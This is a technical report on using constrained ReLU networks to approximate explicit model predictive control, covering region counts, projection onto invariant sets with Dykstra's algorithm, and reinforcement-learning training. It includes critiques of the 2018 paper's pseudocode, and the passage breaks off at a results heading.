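# Approximating explicit model predictive control with constrained neural networks: the 2018 method of Chen, Morari and colleagues

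## Why a ReLU network can stand in for explicit model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) controls a system, such as a chemical reactor or a quadrotor, by planning ahead. At every time step, the controller computes the sequence of inputs that minimises a cost over a future period, applies only the first input, and then plans again from the system's new state. Oil refineries and chemical plants have long used MPC because it directly handles limits such as how far a valve can open or the maximum allowed temperature. The drawback is that the optimisation must finish before the next input is due, which may allow hours in a refinery but only milliseconds in a robot.

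In 2018 Chen, Saulnier and colleagues replaced the optimisation with a small neural network and corrected its commands to keep the system within its limits (*Approximating Explicit Model Predictive Control Using Constrained Neural Networks*). One of the seven authors, Manfred Morari of the University of Pennsylvania, had earlier written *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (2002) with Alberto Bemporad, Vivek Dua and Efstratios Pistikopoulos. That paper showed how to solve such a control problem in advance for every state.

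### The control problem

The method is for a linear system that moves in discrete steps. Its state x is a list of n numbers, such as a position and a velocity, its input u is a list of m numbers, and

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

with fixed matrices A and B. The controller should bring the state to zero cheaply, where each step costs x(k)ᵀ M x(k) + u(k)ᵀ R u(k). The matrix M puts a price on being away from the target and R a price on effort. State and input both have limits, and in each case the permitted values form a polytope: a bounded region with flat sides, the solution set of finitely many linear inequalities.

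Without the limits, the best controller is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), whose input is −K x(k) for a fixed matrix K. The limits usually make planning over an infinite future intractable, so MPC plans only N steps ahead, where N is the horizon. It adds a terminal cost, x(N)ᵀ F x(N), to account for everything after step N, and requires x(N) to lie in a terminal set. F usually comes from the algebraic Riccati equation, which makes the terminal cost equal to the cost LQR would incur from x(N) onward if there were no limits. When the horizon is long enough that every plan ends where LQR would satisfy the limits from then on, this cost is exact, and the N-step problem has the same solution as the infinite one.

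The terminal cost and terminal set also secure two properties that a replacement for MPC could lose. Recursive feasibility means that a permitted input exists now and will exist at every later step under the controller. Asymptotic stability means that the system stays near its target when it starts near it, and converges to it. Suppose that, from any state in the terminal set, LQR respects every limit and keeps the state in the set. Then the unused part of the current plan, with one LQR step added at the end, is a permitted plan for the next time step, so a permitted input always exists. The next plan also has a lower cost than the current one, by at least the cost of the step just taken, and this steady decrease drives the state to zero. Both arguments rely on the controller applying the optimal input. A network that only approximates that input isn't guaranteed either property, so Chen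 and colleagues add a projection step to recover recursive feasibility.

### Solving the problem in advance

Implicit MPC solves the optimisation problem at each time step during operation, whereas explicit MPC solves it beforehand for every state and stores the answer as a formula. Bemporad and colleagues showed that this formula is continuous and piecewise affine, which means that the state space splits into polytopes and on each of them the input is a matrix times the state plus a constant. According to an abstract of the conference version, *The explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*, the controller keeps all the stability and performance properties of MPC but only has to evaluate a linear function during operation.

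A small example shows where the pieces come from. It has one state and one input, with dynamics x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), a one-step horizon, the cost u² + (x + u)², and the limit |u| ≤ 1. Without the limit, setting the derivative of the cost with respect to u to zero gives u = −x/2, which is within the limit when −2 ≤ x ≤ 2. The best permitted input is −1 for x > 2 and 1 for x < −2. The control law therefore has three affine pieces, which meet at x = −2 and x = 2.

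The general case works the same way. If we assume which inequalities hold with equality at the optimum, the optimal plan solves a set of linear equations in which the current state appears linearly, so the plan is an affine function of the state. The assumption is correct for the states that satisfy a further set of linear inequalities, and these states form a polytope. Because R is positive definite, the optimal plan is unique, so the formulas of two neighbouring polytopes must agree on their shared boundary.

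Explicit MPC is hard to scale because there are 2^q ways to choose which of q inequalities are active, and q grows with the number of states, the number of inputs and the horizon. The first test system of Chen and colleagues is a double integrator, which can be pictured as a cart on a line, with position and velocity as the state and acceleration as the input. They limited position to ±6, velocity to ±1 and input to ±2, with a time step of 0.1 and a horizon of 15. The limits they list come to 92 inequalities, which allow at most about 5 × 10²⁷ regions, but the optimal law has only 439. The upper bound is therefore a poor predictor of the number of regions, though that number does grow with the size of the problem. For their second system, with four states, two inputs and a horizon of 10, they judged the explicit law already burdensome to compute and took their reference values from implicit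 MPC.

The explicit law can also be impractical to use even after it has been computed. The controller must store the boundaries and formula for each region, and at every step find the region that contains the current state. A binary search tree makes the search time logarithmic in the number of regions, but building the tree can itself be intractable for larger problems, as Karg and Lucia (2018) point out in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*.

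Researchers had been using approximations to avoid this problem for years. In 1995, Parisini and Zoppoli trained a neural network to imitate a receding-horizon controller for nonlinear systems without constraints. Soon after the 2002 result, Haimovich, Seron and colleagues, in *A Neural Approximation to the Explicit Solution of Constrained Linear MPC*, kept the exact affine formulas in a table and used a network only to pick the right one. That network needed one output unit per formula, so it grew with the problem, and they conceded that newer methods could outperform it. In 2010, Morari and Colin Jones built piecewise affine approximations of the optimal cost and derived a control law from them. In 2011, with Summers, Jones and Lygeros, Morari approximated both the cost and the control law on a hierarchical sparse grid. Both of those methods construct a partition of the state space, whereas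 in the 2018 method the partition results from training the network.

### A network of the same form

A ReLU network consists of layers of units. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before, adds a constant, and outputs the larger of zero and the result. The output layer is a weighted sum plus a constant, with no such cut-off. The three-piece law above needs only two hidden units:

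u = 1 − ½ max(0, x + 2) + ½ max(0, x − 2)

Both units output zero below x = −2, so u = 1. Between −2 and 2 only the first unit is on, and u = 1 − (x + 2)/2 = −x/2. Above 2 both are on, their slopes cancel, and u = −1. The network therefore reproduces the MPC law exactly, with no training. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) includes a corollary that generalizes this to piecewise linear functions of one variable. A function with p pieces needs only p − 1 hidden units in one layer if its leftmost or rightmost piece is flat, as it is for a control law that saturates at an input limit.

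With several inputs, each first-layer unit switches on along a flat boundary (a line, if there are two inputs), and these boundaries cut the state space into polytopes. The first layer is affine on each polytope, so the second-layer units cut each polytope again along flat boundaries. In the input space, a second-layer boundary bends where it crosses a first-layer boundary, as *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* (Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka, 2020) illustrates. With any number of layers, the network is a continuous piecewise affine function on polytopes, which is also what explicit MPC produces. The network controller runs the same few multiplications and comparisons for every state, so it never has to look up a region.

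### Sizing the network by counting regions

Chen and colleagues based the size of the network on the number of regions. For the double integrator, they chose two hidden layers of 8 units and reported that such a network can form at least 576 regions, more than the 439 in the optimal law.

The formula behind that figure comes from Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. For n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of n units each, with n at least n₀, the largest number of regions that some choice of weights produces is at least

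⌊n/n₀⌋^((L−1)·n₀) × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n₀)]

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j things out of n.

The proof is a construction, and it is worth following because it shows what kind of regions these are. Split the 8 units of the first layer into two groups of four, one for each input. A group of four can compute a zigzag:

max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 2) − 2 max(0, x − 3)

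This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2, then rises and falls again, so it folds four unit intervals onto one. Folding both inputs this way maps a grid of 4 × 4 = 16 squares onto a single square. The 8 units of the second layer then draw 8 lines across that square, and 8 lines in general position make 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 pieces. Each piece appears in all 16 squares of the original grid, which gives 16 × 37 = 592 regions.

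The theorem therefore gives 592, but Chen and colleagues report 576. Their figure is 16 × 36, the result of leaving the term C(8, 0) = 1 out of the sum. The 2018 paper also counts the output layer in L, whereas Montúfar and colleagues count only hidden layers, so applying its printed formula literally gives 16 × 16 × 2 = 512. Karg and Lucia misprint the formula differently, putting the number of layers in the sum where the number of units belongs, which would give 64. Using 576 or 512 instead of the correct 592 would not change the comparison with 439.

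This network can have at most 37 × 37 = 1,369 regions, according to an upper bound that Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka quote. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, tightened bounds of this kind and gave a way to count a particular network's regions exactly, using mixed-integer programming. The exact count is more useful than a bound once a network exists.

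Depth lets a network form more regions with the same number of units. In a single hidden layer, the same 16 units could form at most 1 + 16 + 120 = 137 regions, and it would take 30 units to exceed 439. Adding a third layer of 8 units to the two-input network would add 72 parameters and multiply the guaranteed number of regions by 16. Karg and Lucia's main motivation is that memory grows linearly with the number of layers, while the attainable number of regions grows exponentially.

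### What the region count leaves open

The argument is hard to apply in practice because it requires knowing how many regions the optimal law has. Chen and colleagues knew there were 439 because someone had computed the law, but the method is meant for problems where nobody can compute it. For those problems, the count has to come from a guess or from a smaller version of the problem.

A more serious problem is that the theorem concerns only the maximum number of regions the network can produce. It does not show that the network can produce a given arrangement of that many regions, let alone the right affine formula on each. The 592 regions in the proof are 16 mirrored copies of one pattern, and an optimal control law need not have that structure.

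The network with two layers of 8 has 24 + 72 + 9 = 105 weights and constants. An affine function of two variables has three coefficients, so 439 independent functions would need 1,317. As Montúfar and colleagues note, the number of parameters caps the dimension of the set of functions that a network can compute, so 105 parameters cannot cover every law with 439 free pieces. For the four-state system, Chen and colleagues used three hidden layers of 16 units. By the formula, such a network can form at least 165 million regions, but it has only 658 parameters, so the number of regions is a poor measure of how many different control laws it can represent.

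The figure of 1,317 coefficients overstates what the network must match, because the pieces of an MPC law are far from independent. The law is continuous, so neighbouring formulas must agree along their shared boundary, and many regions where the input is at its limit share one constant formula. Haimovich and colleagues found 201 regions but only 93 distinct formulas for a double integrator with a different input limit and a horizon of 10. If the same proportion held for the 439 regions, which is only a rough guess, about 200 formulas and 600 coefficients would remain, still several times the small network's 105 parameters. An exact match therefore looks unlikely, and the case for the small network has to rest on approximation.

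### How large is large enough?

A ReLU network of unrestricted size can match the control law exactly. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) states that every continuous piecewise affine function of n variables has an exact representation as a ReLU network of depth at most ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ + 1, where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and the depth includes the output layer. For two states, two hidden layers are therefore enough, and Chen and colleagues chose that depth. The theorem does not limit the width, and according to *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions* (2022), no bound on the number of units appeared until 2020.

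Karg and Lucia had by then found another route, with narrow and very deep networks. They treat each control input separately and write its law as the difference of two convex piecewise affine functions. A convex function of this kind is the maximum of its own affine pieces, and a ReLU network can compute a maximum by taking in one piece per layer, with n units to pass the state along and one more to carry the largest value so far. The result is that 2m networks, two for each of the m inputs, represent any explicit MPC law exactly. Each has n + 1 units per layer and as many layers as its convex function has regions. (The construction needs states between 0 and 1 and non-negative outputs, which a rescaling provides.)

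This shows that a ReLU network can express an MPC law, but the construction saves no memory. With two states, each layer after the first has 12 parameters and accounts for one affine piece, which three coefficients could describe. The depth also depends on the number of regions in the two convex functions, which may be far from the number in the original law. Karg and Lucia therefore use the theorem as motivation and, in practice, train much smaller networks that approximate the law.

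What a designer would really like to know is how large a network must be to come within a given error. In January 2026 Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, gave the first explicit answer that also covers the behaviour of the controlled system. Their bound does not depend explicitly on the number of regions. It depends on how steep the law is. Let L be the largest rate at which the optimal input changes with the state, δ the permitted error, D the distance from the origin to the farthest state covered, and ρ the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance from the origin to the edge of the permitted inputs. Choose whole numbers w and d with

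w² d² log₃(w + 2) ≥ (524 · √(nm) · ρ · D · L / δ)ⁿ

Then some network with width roughly m · 3^(n+3) · w and depth roughly 11d stays within the error δ and the input limits. With this network as the controller, the system converges to a small set around the target, whose size shrinks in proportion to δ.

The bound avoids the growth in the number of regions, but its exponent n makes it grow exponentially with the number of states. For a system of oscillating masses with 12 states, Li and You put the right-hand side at about 10⁶⁷. They also worked through a two-dimensional example, a double integrator with a coarser time step than the 2018 example and an optimal law of 115 regions. Even there, one network that satisfies the bound has 2,223 layers, each about 666,000 units wide, or some 9.9 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

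They then trained a network with three hidden layers of 8 units each and 177 parameters for the same system. Its training target was the MPC law with inputs held slightly inside their limits. They proved by mixed-integer programming that the network differs from this target by at most 1.43 × 10⁻⁵ anywhere in the region the guarantee covers, where inputs range from −1 to 1. The guarantee therefore applies to the small network too. The 115 affine pieces of the optimal law together have 345 coefficients, nearly twice as many as the network has parameters, but on 72 per cent of that region the optimal input is at one of its two limits.

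## Keeping the network's commands within the limits

Even a network as accurate as Li and You's can push a system past a limit, because a good controller often works right at the edge of what is allowed. The double integrator from the 2018 paper, the cart on a line, shows how little room there can be. With position p and velocity v, one time step of 0.1 gives

p(k+1) = p(k) + 0.1 v(k) + 0.005 u(k)

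v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.1 u(k)

The limits are as before: ±6 for position, ±1 for velocity and ±2 for the input. Suppose the cart is at position 5.8 with velocity 0.9. If it brakes with u = −2 at every step, its position climbs to exactly 6 and then falls. If the first command is −1.99 instead and the cart brakes fully from then on, its position reaches 6.00045. (The numerical cases with the cart in this section are worked illustrations and do not come from the paper.)

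In their review of the field, *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023) point out that such errors can also grow once the network is controlling the system.

Clipping the network's output to ±2 doesn't guarantee that the cart stays within its limits. At position 5.9 and velocity 0.9, the cart is within all of them, but full braking takes it to 5.98 and then to 6.04, which is past the position limit. Any other input would leave it further along, so no input can keep it within the limit. Checking one step ahead doesn't help either, because the check would allow the cart to enter this state. The controller has to keep the cart out of such states.

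### The states from which the limits can still hold

Chen and colleagues do this with the maximal control invariant set, written C here. It contains every state from which some sequence of permitted inputs keeps the system within its limits forever. The state (5.9, 0.9) is therefore outside C.

For the cart, we can find C by hand. After k steps of full braking from (p, v), the position is p + 0.1kv − 0.01k². The cart can stay within the upper position limit forever only if this position is at most 6 for every k, and a mirror-image condition applies at the lower limit. Because v is at most 1, only the first five steps matter. At velocity 0.9 the cart must be no further than 5.8, and at full speed no further than 5.75. C is the rectangle set by the position and velocity limits with two opposite corners cut off, which makes it a polygon with 14 sides.

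The permitted inputs at a state x are those that respect the input limits and lead to a state in C:

R(x) = { u within the input limits : Ax + Bu lies in C }

(This set has nothing to do with the cost matrix R.) Suppose the cart is at (5.7, 0.9) and the network proposes u = 1. The next state would be (5.795, 1.0), which is within the plain limits, but full braking from there gives positions of 5.885, 5.955 and 6.005. To find what R(x) allows, note that an input u leads to position 5.79 + 0.005u and velocity 0.9 + 0.1u. The strictest condition comes from five further steps of braking:

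5.79 + 0.005u + 0.5(0.9 + 0.1u) − 0.25 ≤ 6

This simplifies to 0.055u ≤ 0.01, so u can be at most 2/11, or about 0.18. R(x) is the interval from −2 to 0.18, and the controller applies 0.18. The cart still speeds up slightly, because the correction changes the command only as much as necessary.

### The projection and why it works

In general, the controller replaces the network's output û with the nearest point of R(x). If C is the set of states with Gx ≤ g, and the input limits are Hu ≤ h, this projection is a quadratic program:

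minimise ‖u − û‖² over u, subject to GBu ≤ g − GAx and Hu ≤ h

The matrices GB and GA are fixed, so each new state changes only the right-hand side of the first inequality. The program is also much smaller than the one MPC solves. For the cart, it has one unknown, compared with 15 unknown inputs for MPC with a horizon of 15. For the paper's four-state system, it has two unknowns instead of 20.

Recursive feasibility follows by induction. Suppose the current state x is in C. By definition, some sequence of permitted inputs keeps the system within its limits for ever. After the first input, the rest of the sequence still does so, which means the next state is also in C. The first input therefore belongs to R(x), so R(x) is not empty. Whichever member of R(x) the controller applies, the next state is in C, and the argument repeats. Since every state in C is within the limits, a system that starts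 in C never breaks them.

The proof doesn't rely on any property of the network, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the network's size or how well it was trained. An untrained network with random weights would be just as safe. The projection also never rules out the best command. The optimal input for the infinite-horizon problem is always in R(x), because it begins a sequence that stays within the limits for ever.

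### Dykstra's algorithm

Any quadratic programming solver could compute the projection. Chen and colleagues chose Dykstra's algorithm, which needs only the projection onto one half-space at a time, where a half-space is the set of points that satisfy a single linear inequality cᵀu ≤ d. That projection has a simple formula. If u satisfies the inequality, it stays where it is; otherwise it moves straight to the boundary, by subtracting (cᵀu − d)c/‖c‖². The algorithm starts from û and goes through the half-spaces in turn. At each one it does the following:

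1. Undo the change that the previous projection onto this half-space made. In the first pass there is nothing to undo.
2. Project the result onto the half-space.
3. Store the change that this projection made, for use in the next pass.

After the last half-space, Dykstra's algorithm returns to the first. Without the stored corrections, it would be plain alternating projection, which finds a permitted point but not necessarily the nearest one. *On Dykstra's algorithm* (Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that we can read as a controller with two inputs. The constraints are u₂ ≤ 0 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0, and the network outputs (1, 1). The nearest permitted point is (0, 0). The first pass goes to (1, 0) and then to (0.5, −0.5), which satisfies both constraints. Alternating projection would stay there. With the corrections, the second pass ends at (0.25, −0.25), the third at (0.125,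 −0.125), and so on towards (0, 0).

Chen and colleagues stop the algorithm as soon as every constraint holds. In this example, it would stop at (0.5, −0.5), about 1.58 from the proposed command, although a change of 1.41 would have been enough. That point is not the exact projection that their formula describes. Stopping early doesn't affect safety, since the induction works for any member of R(x), but it can make the controller change a command more than necessary. With a single input, R(x) is an interval, and one pass through the half-spaces gives the exact projection, as it does for the cart.

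The algorithm converges only in the limit, which is a more serious difficulty for a controller with a deadline. No fixed number of passes guarantees a point that satisfies all the constraints. The algorithm can also stall, repeating the same points on each pass while only the stored corrections change. Bauschke and colleagues proved that, for a square crossed by a line, the stall can last arbitrarily long, growing in proportion to how far out the starting point lies. During the stall, each pass returns to a corner of the square that is not on the line, so a rule that stops the algorithm once every constraint holds would not end the stall. Raw network commands far outside the limits are therefore poor starting points for this algorithm.

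*Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm* (Vestini and Kempf, 2025) gives a way to skip stalls when the constraint sets are half-spaces. During a stall, the corrections change by a constant amount in each pass. Dividing a stored correction by that amount shows when its half-space will drop out, and the stall ends when the first one does. The modified algorithm detects a stall, computes its length and updates all the corrections at once. In a test with a square and a line, the original algorithm stalled until its 16th pass, while the modified one detected the stall at the second pass and skipped 14. The modified algorithm still converges only in the limit, so a real-time controller needs a fallback for when time runs out.

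Chen and colleagues did not report how long the projection takes, and Gonzalez Arango and colleagues consider its overhead significant.

### What the guarantee assumes

The induction holds only if the model is exact, there are no disturbances and the starting state is in C. At (5.8, 0.9) the only permitted command is full braking, which takes the cart to exactly 6, so any disturbance that pushes it further violates the limit. If the system is within its limits but outside C, R(x) is empty and the quadratic program has no solution. A designer has to decide in advance what the controller should do in that case.

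The method also needs C, which Chen and colleagues assume can be computed. The standard algorithm starts with all the states within the limits and keeps those from which some permitted input leads back into the set. It repeats this with the smaller set until the set stops changing. For the cart this takes five rounds. In Biel's lecture notes, *Geometric Theory for Constrained Linear Systems*, an unstable system with two states takes 33. Each round eliminates the input from a system of inequalities by pairing every lower bound on the input with every upper bound, so the number of inequalities can grow quickly.

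The algorithm may also never finish, and stopping it early isn't safe. Fiacchini and Alamir explain in *Computing control invariant sets is easy* (2017) that its intermediate sets contain C but are not control invariant. If we stopped after four rounds for the cart, the set would still include (5.755, 1). From there the cart can stay within its limits for four steps, but on the fifth it reaches 6.005.

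A better option is to use a smaller set that is control invariant. The induction works for any such set, though the region of operation is smaller and the command is sometimes more cautious. Fiacchini and Alamir construct one by starting with a simple shape, such as a box, and testing whether every state in the box can return to it in exactly N steps. If so, they take all the states that can reach the box in 1, 2, … or N steps, together with all weighted averages of those states. They can include the averages because the system is linear, so the same average of the inputs leads to the same average of the next states. If the result exceeds the state limits, they can shrink it until it fits.

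Their contribution is to perform the test by linear programming, without computing the intermediate sets explicitly. For a system with 20 states and 10 inputs, and N = 15, this took less than two seconds. The approach removes much of the difficulty with C, but it describes the set using extra variables rather than as a plain list of inequalities on the state. The projection then has to include those variables, which suits an ordinary quadratic programming solver better than the 2018 paper's half-space scheme. Members of the original team later stopped using the invariant set.

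### Disturbances and nonlinear constraints

We can handle disturbances by using a robust control invariant set, in which every state has a permitted input that keeps the next state in the set for every disturbance within a given bound. We then allow only the inputs that do this, and the same induction applies.

In *Toward Safe Dose Delivery in Plasma Medicine* (2020), Bonzanini, Paulson and colleagues tested this on a helium plasma jet, a device for treating wounds and tumours. The controller had to deliver a set dose of heat while keeping the surface between 33 and 41 °C. The controller's model was linear with two states, but the dose depends exponentially on temperature, so the method behind explicit MPC did not apply. They trained a network with five hidden layers of 6 units to imitate the full controller, then simulated the network with the disturbance fixed at its worst value, 1.25 °C.

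The network behaved very much like the full controller, and the temperature exceeded its limit. This happened mainly because the optimisation that the network imitated did not account for disturbances, so a perfect copy would have been no safer. With the projection, the temperature stayed within bounds, but the treatment took about 35 per cent longer. Experiments on the real jet, repeated three times, showed the same pattern.

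This is good evidence that the projection can protect a real device, but also that it can greatly reduce performance when the set allows for the worst case. The guarantee is only as reliable as the bound on the disturbance, which Bonzanini and colleagues estimated from the largest prediction error in data they had not used to fit the model.

They also avoided iterative projection. The projection is a quadratic program that depends on the state and the network's output, so they solved it in advance, as explicit MPC does with the control problem. Computing a command took about 2 milliseconds with the projection and 0.5 without it. This works well for two states and two inputs, but it brings back the stored regions that the network was meant to replace. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues doubt that it would scale to large systems.

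Nonlinear systems pose a different problem. R(x) is then generally not a polytope, and there may be no practical way to compute the nearest permitted input. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, replace the exact projection with a series of small corrections. At each step they approximate the constraints by linear ones around the current output y and update it to

y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r

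where r lists the amounts by which y violates the constraints, J contains the slopes of the constraints, and ε is a positive number that keeps the steps short. They prove that the violations shrink towards zero at a geometric rate if the constraints are smooth enough, ε is large enough, and the slopes always indicate a way to reduce any remaining violation.

They tested the method on a wheeled robot that had to drive around an obstacle. The network produced a whole ten-step plan with 50 variables and 80 constraints, and the method applied 500 corrections to each plan. Over 100 starting states, the plans' objective values were on average 1.4 per cent above the optimum, and 18 per cent above it in the worst case. The corrected plans still violated the constraints slightly, by at most 0.058 in the equations of motion and about 0.006 in the obstacle constraint.

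HardNet++ can thus approximately replace the projection, but not the invariant set C. The robot's problem has no terminal invariant set, so a plan that avoids the obstacle for ten steps does not guarantee that a permitted plan will exist at the eleventh. A designer who wants recursive feasibility for a nonlinear system still has to find an invariant set.

### Feasibility does not imply stability

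A controller can always respect every limit and still fail to bring the cart to its target. If the cart is at rest at position 3 and the network always outputs zero, the cart stays at 3. The projection never changes this output because zero is a permitted input there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not guarantee stability.

Biel points out that, for some systems, C contains states from which no controller could reach the target. One example is x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), with inputs between −1 and 1 and states between −5 and 5. Here C is the interval from −1 to 1, because outside it the state grows in magnitude whatever the input. At x = 1 the only permitted input is −1, which keeps the state at 1 forever.

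For stability, the permitted inputs must also bring the system closer to its target. According to Bonzanini and colleagues, Paulson and Mesbah (2020) added this requirement to the projection using a polyhedral Lyapunov function, a piecewise linear measure of distance from the target that must decrease over time. Under disturbances, this guarantees input-to-state stability, meaning the system settles near its target, at a distance that depends on the size of the disturbance.

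## Training the controller and measuring its performance

Because the projection keeps any network within the limits, training only has to reduce the control cost. Chen and colleagues trained their network without using any MPC solutions. They first fitted it to a much simpler controller, LQR with its commands projected, and then improved it by reinforcement learning, which means trying out inputs and adjusting the network according to the resulting control cost. Designers train most neural controllers of this kind by imitation learning instead, solving the MPC problem at many states and fitting the network to the solutions. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) survey that approach in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*.

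### Why not imitate MPC?

Chen and colleagues concede that imitation might work well for linear systems but object that it would be hard to extend to nonlinear ones, where every training example requires solving a nonlinear MPC problem. The number of examples also grows quickly with the size of the system. Krishnamoorthy (2023) points out in *An Improved Data Augmentation Scheme for Model Predictive Control Policy Approximation* that taking s samples along each of n state dimensions means solving sⁿ problems. With ten samples per dimension, that is 10,000 problems for four states and 10¹² for twelve.

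Other researchers have used imitation on nonlinear systems. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) published a supervised method for a wide class of them in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*. Krishnamoorthy gets many training examples from each solved problem by calculating how the optimal input changes around the solved state. Cao and Borrelli (2026) trained a controller by imitation for a nonlinear racing task in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*. Members of the original team also used solved MPC problems as training data again in *Large scale model predictive control with neural networks and primal active sets* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

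Reinforcement learning has to cover the state space too. In the 2018 method, each sample at the full horizon of 15 takes two 15-step simulations, with projections at every step. For a linear system, this may not be less work than solving one MPC problem with 15 unknowns.

A better argument for reinforcement learning is that it minimises the control cost itself. Imitation usually minimises the squared difference between the control inputs chosen by the network and by MPC, which, as Reiter and colleagues note, ignores that cost. The same input error can raise the cost considerably in one state and do no harm in another. A small network probably can't match the optimal control law exactly, so it matters in which states its errors occur.

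### How the policy gradient works

During training, the controller in state x deliberately draws its input u at random from a normal distribution centred on f(x), the network's output after projection. The update then moves f(x) towards u if u performs better than average on the control objective, and away from u if it performs worse.

The comparison uses the advantage, A(x, u) = Q(x, u) − V(x). Here Q is the cost of applying u now and following the controller afterwards, and V is the average cost of following the controller from the start. Because these are costs, a good input has a negative advantage. The update is

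θ ← θ − α · A(x, u) · ∇f(x) · Σ⁻¹ (u − f(x))

where θ stands for the network's weights and constants, α is the step size, ∇f(x) describes how the output changes with θ, and Σ is the covariance of the random inputs.

The one-state example from the start of the report shows why this works. At x = 1 the cost is u² + (1 + u)², and the best input is −0.5. Suppose the network outputs −0.2 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the controller tries either −0.4 or 0 with equal probability, which gives a standard deviation of 0.2. The two costs are 0.52 and 1, with an average of 0.76, so the advantages are −0.24 and 0.24. If θ is the output itself, the update is −1.2α in both cases, which moves the output towards −0.5. This is the same step that gradient descent would take, since the slope of the cost at −0.2 is 1.2.

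With Q in place of A, the two updates would be +2.6α and −5α. Their average would still be −1.2α, but a single sample could move the output the wrong way. Subtracting V leaves the average unchanged and makes the updates much less noisy.

Many reinforcement learning methods learn the cost function and derive the controller from it. Chen and colleagues preferred to learn the control law directly because it is piecewise affine, like a ReLU network, whereas the optimal cost is piecewise quadratic.

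### The training procedure

The initial fit needs no simulation. The algorithm samples states from the invariant set C, computes the LQR input −Kx for each, projects it onto the permitted inputs, and fits the network to the results by least squares. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw states uniformly from C and, for each one, a random input centred on f(x).
2. Simulate the known model twice from each state. One run begins with the drawn input and the other draws its own first input. Both then follow the random controller, with every input projected.
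3. Add up the cost of each run and add the LQR terminal cost, xᵀFx, at its final state. The difference between the two totals is an estimate of the advantage.
4. Keep the inputs that did better than the comparison run, and draw more until the batch is full.
5. Update the network.
6. When the updates stop helping, lengthen the simulated runs by one step and continue, until they reach the full horizon N.

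The random variation shrinks to zero by the end, which leaves a deterministic controller.

The terminal cost makes short simulations useful, but it is calculated as if LQR could control the system from the last simulated state onward without reaching a limit. A one-step run leaves out nearly all the effects of the limits, so the problem is close to the one that LQR solves. Longer runs include more of these effects. Starting with an easy version of a problem and making it harder in stages is called curriculum learning. Chen and colleagues credit it with faster training and fewer poor local optima, but they don't report a comparison with training that doesn't use it.

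### Errors in the printed algorithm

The paper's pseudocode, Algorithm 1, has a sign error that implementers need to correct. In the initial fit, it adds the gradient of the squared error to the parameters, which increases the error. It should subtract the gradient.

The rule for selecting samples has a sign problem as well. Algorithm 1 keeps inputs with A > 0, which the paper describes as learning from good outcomes and ignoring bad ones. But the paper defines A as excess cost, so A > 0 selects the inputs that did worse. Selecting inputs with A < 0 and leaving the update as printed would make the method consistent. So would defining the advantage as V − Q, keeping inputs with positive values and changing the minus sign in the update to a plus. Changing only the sign of the update would train the controller to increase its cost.

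The printed combination differs from the method that the text describes, but this is easy to miss because the combination may still appear to work. It pushes the controller away from high-cost inputs, which often lowers the cost.

Algorithm 1 also empties its batch at the start of each sampling pass, so it discards everything it has accepted unless one pass fills the batch. It should empty the batch only once, before the first pass. The loop over the horizon never uses its stage counter, which presumably should replace N in the advantage formula. The paper doesn't report the learning rate, the batch sizes or how quickly the random variation shrinks, so the training can't be replicated exactly from the text alone.

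Keeping only the good samples means the average update is no longer the true gradient, even with the signs corrected. Chen and colleagues report better results with this rule but give no figures for training without it.

### How the projection affects learning

Suppose the cart is again at position 5.7 with velocity 0.9, where the largest permitted input is about 0.18. If the network's output before projection is 1, the projection reduces it to 0.18. About half of the random inputs drawn around 0.18 are then too large, and a second projection reduces them all to 0.18.

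Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) proved in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that the update must then use the input the controller drew, together with the cost of the input it applied. Algorithm 1 appears to do this. The applied inputs never exceed 0.18, so their deviations from f(x) do not average to zero. If the update used them instead of the drawn inputs, subtracting V would change the average update.

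The factor ∇f(x) causes a more serious problem, because f includes the projection. Gros and colleagues showed that projection removes from this gradient every direction perpendicular to an active constraint. The cart has only one input, so an active constraint makes the gradient zero. Changing the network's proposal from 1 to 0.9 still gives a command of 0.18, so this state contributes nothing to the update, even if braking would be better. The network can improve there only through updates at other states. The initial fit has the same weakness. The 2018 paper doesn't explain how the method differentiates through Dykstra's algorithm.

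Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) tested the effect in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, with four tasks and seven training runs per method. When they trained deterministic controllers with gradients passing through the projection, several runs failed to converge. Penalising the squared distance between the proposed and projected inputs largely solved this. A simpler design for the 2018 method would centre the random inputs on the network's raw output and treat the projection as part of the simulated system, so that the gradient no longer passes through it. The penalty would still be useful, because proposed inputs that project to the same input have the same cost, however far outside the limits they are.

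Chen and colleagues also claim that policy gradients converge to a locally optimal controller. The theorem behind this claim uses an average over the states that the controller visits, whereas their algorithm draws states uniformly from C. Uniform sampling makes sense for a controller that may have to start anywhere in C, but the theorem doesn't automatically guarantee convergence with it.

### Results on the double integrator

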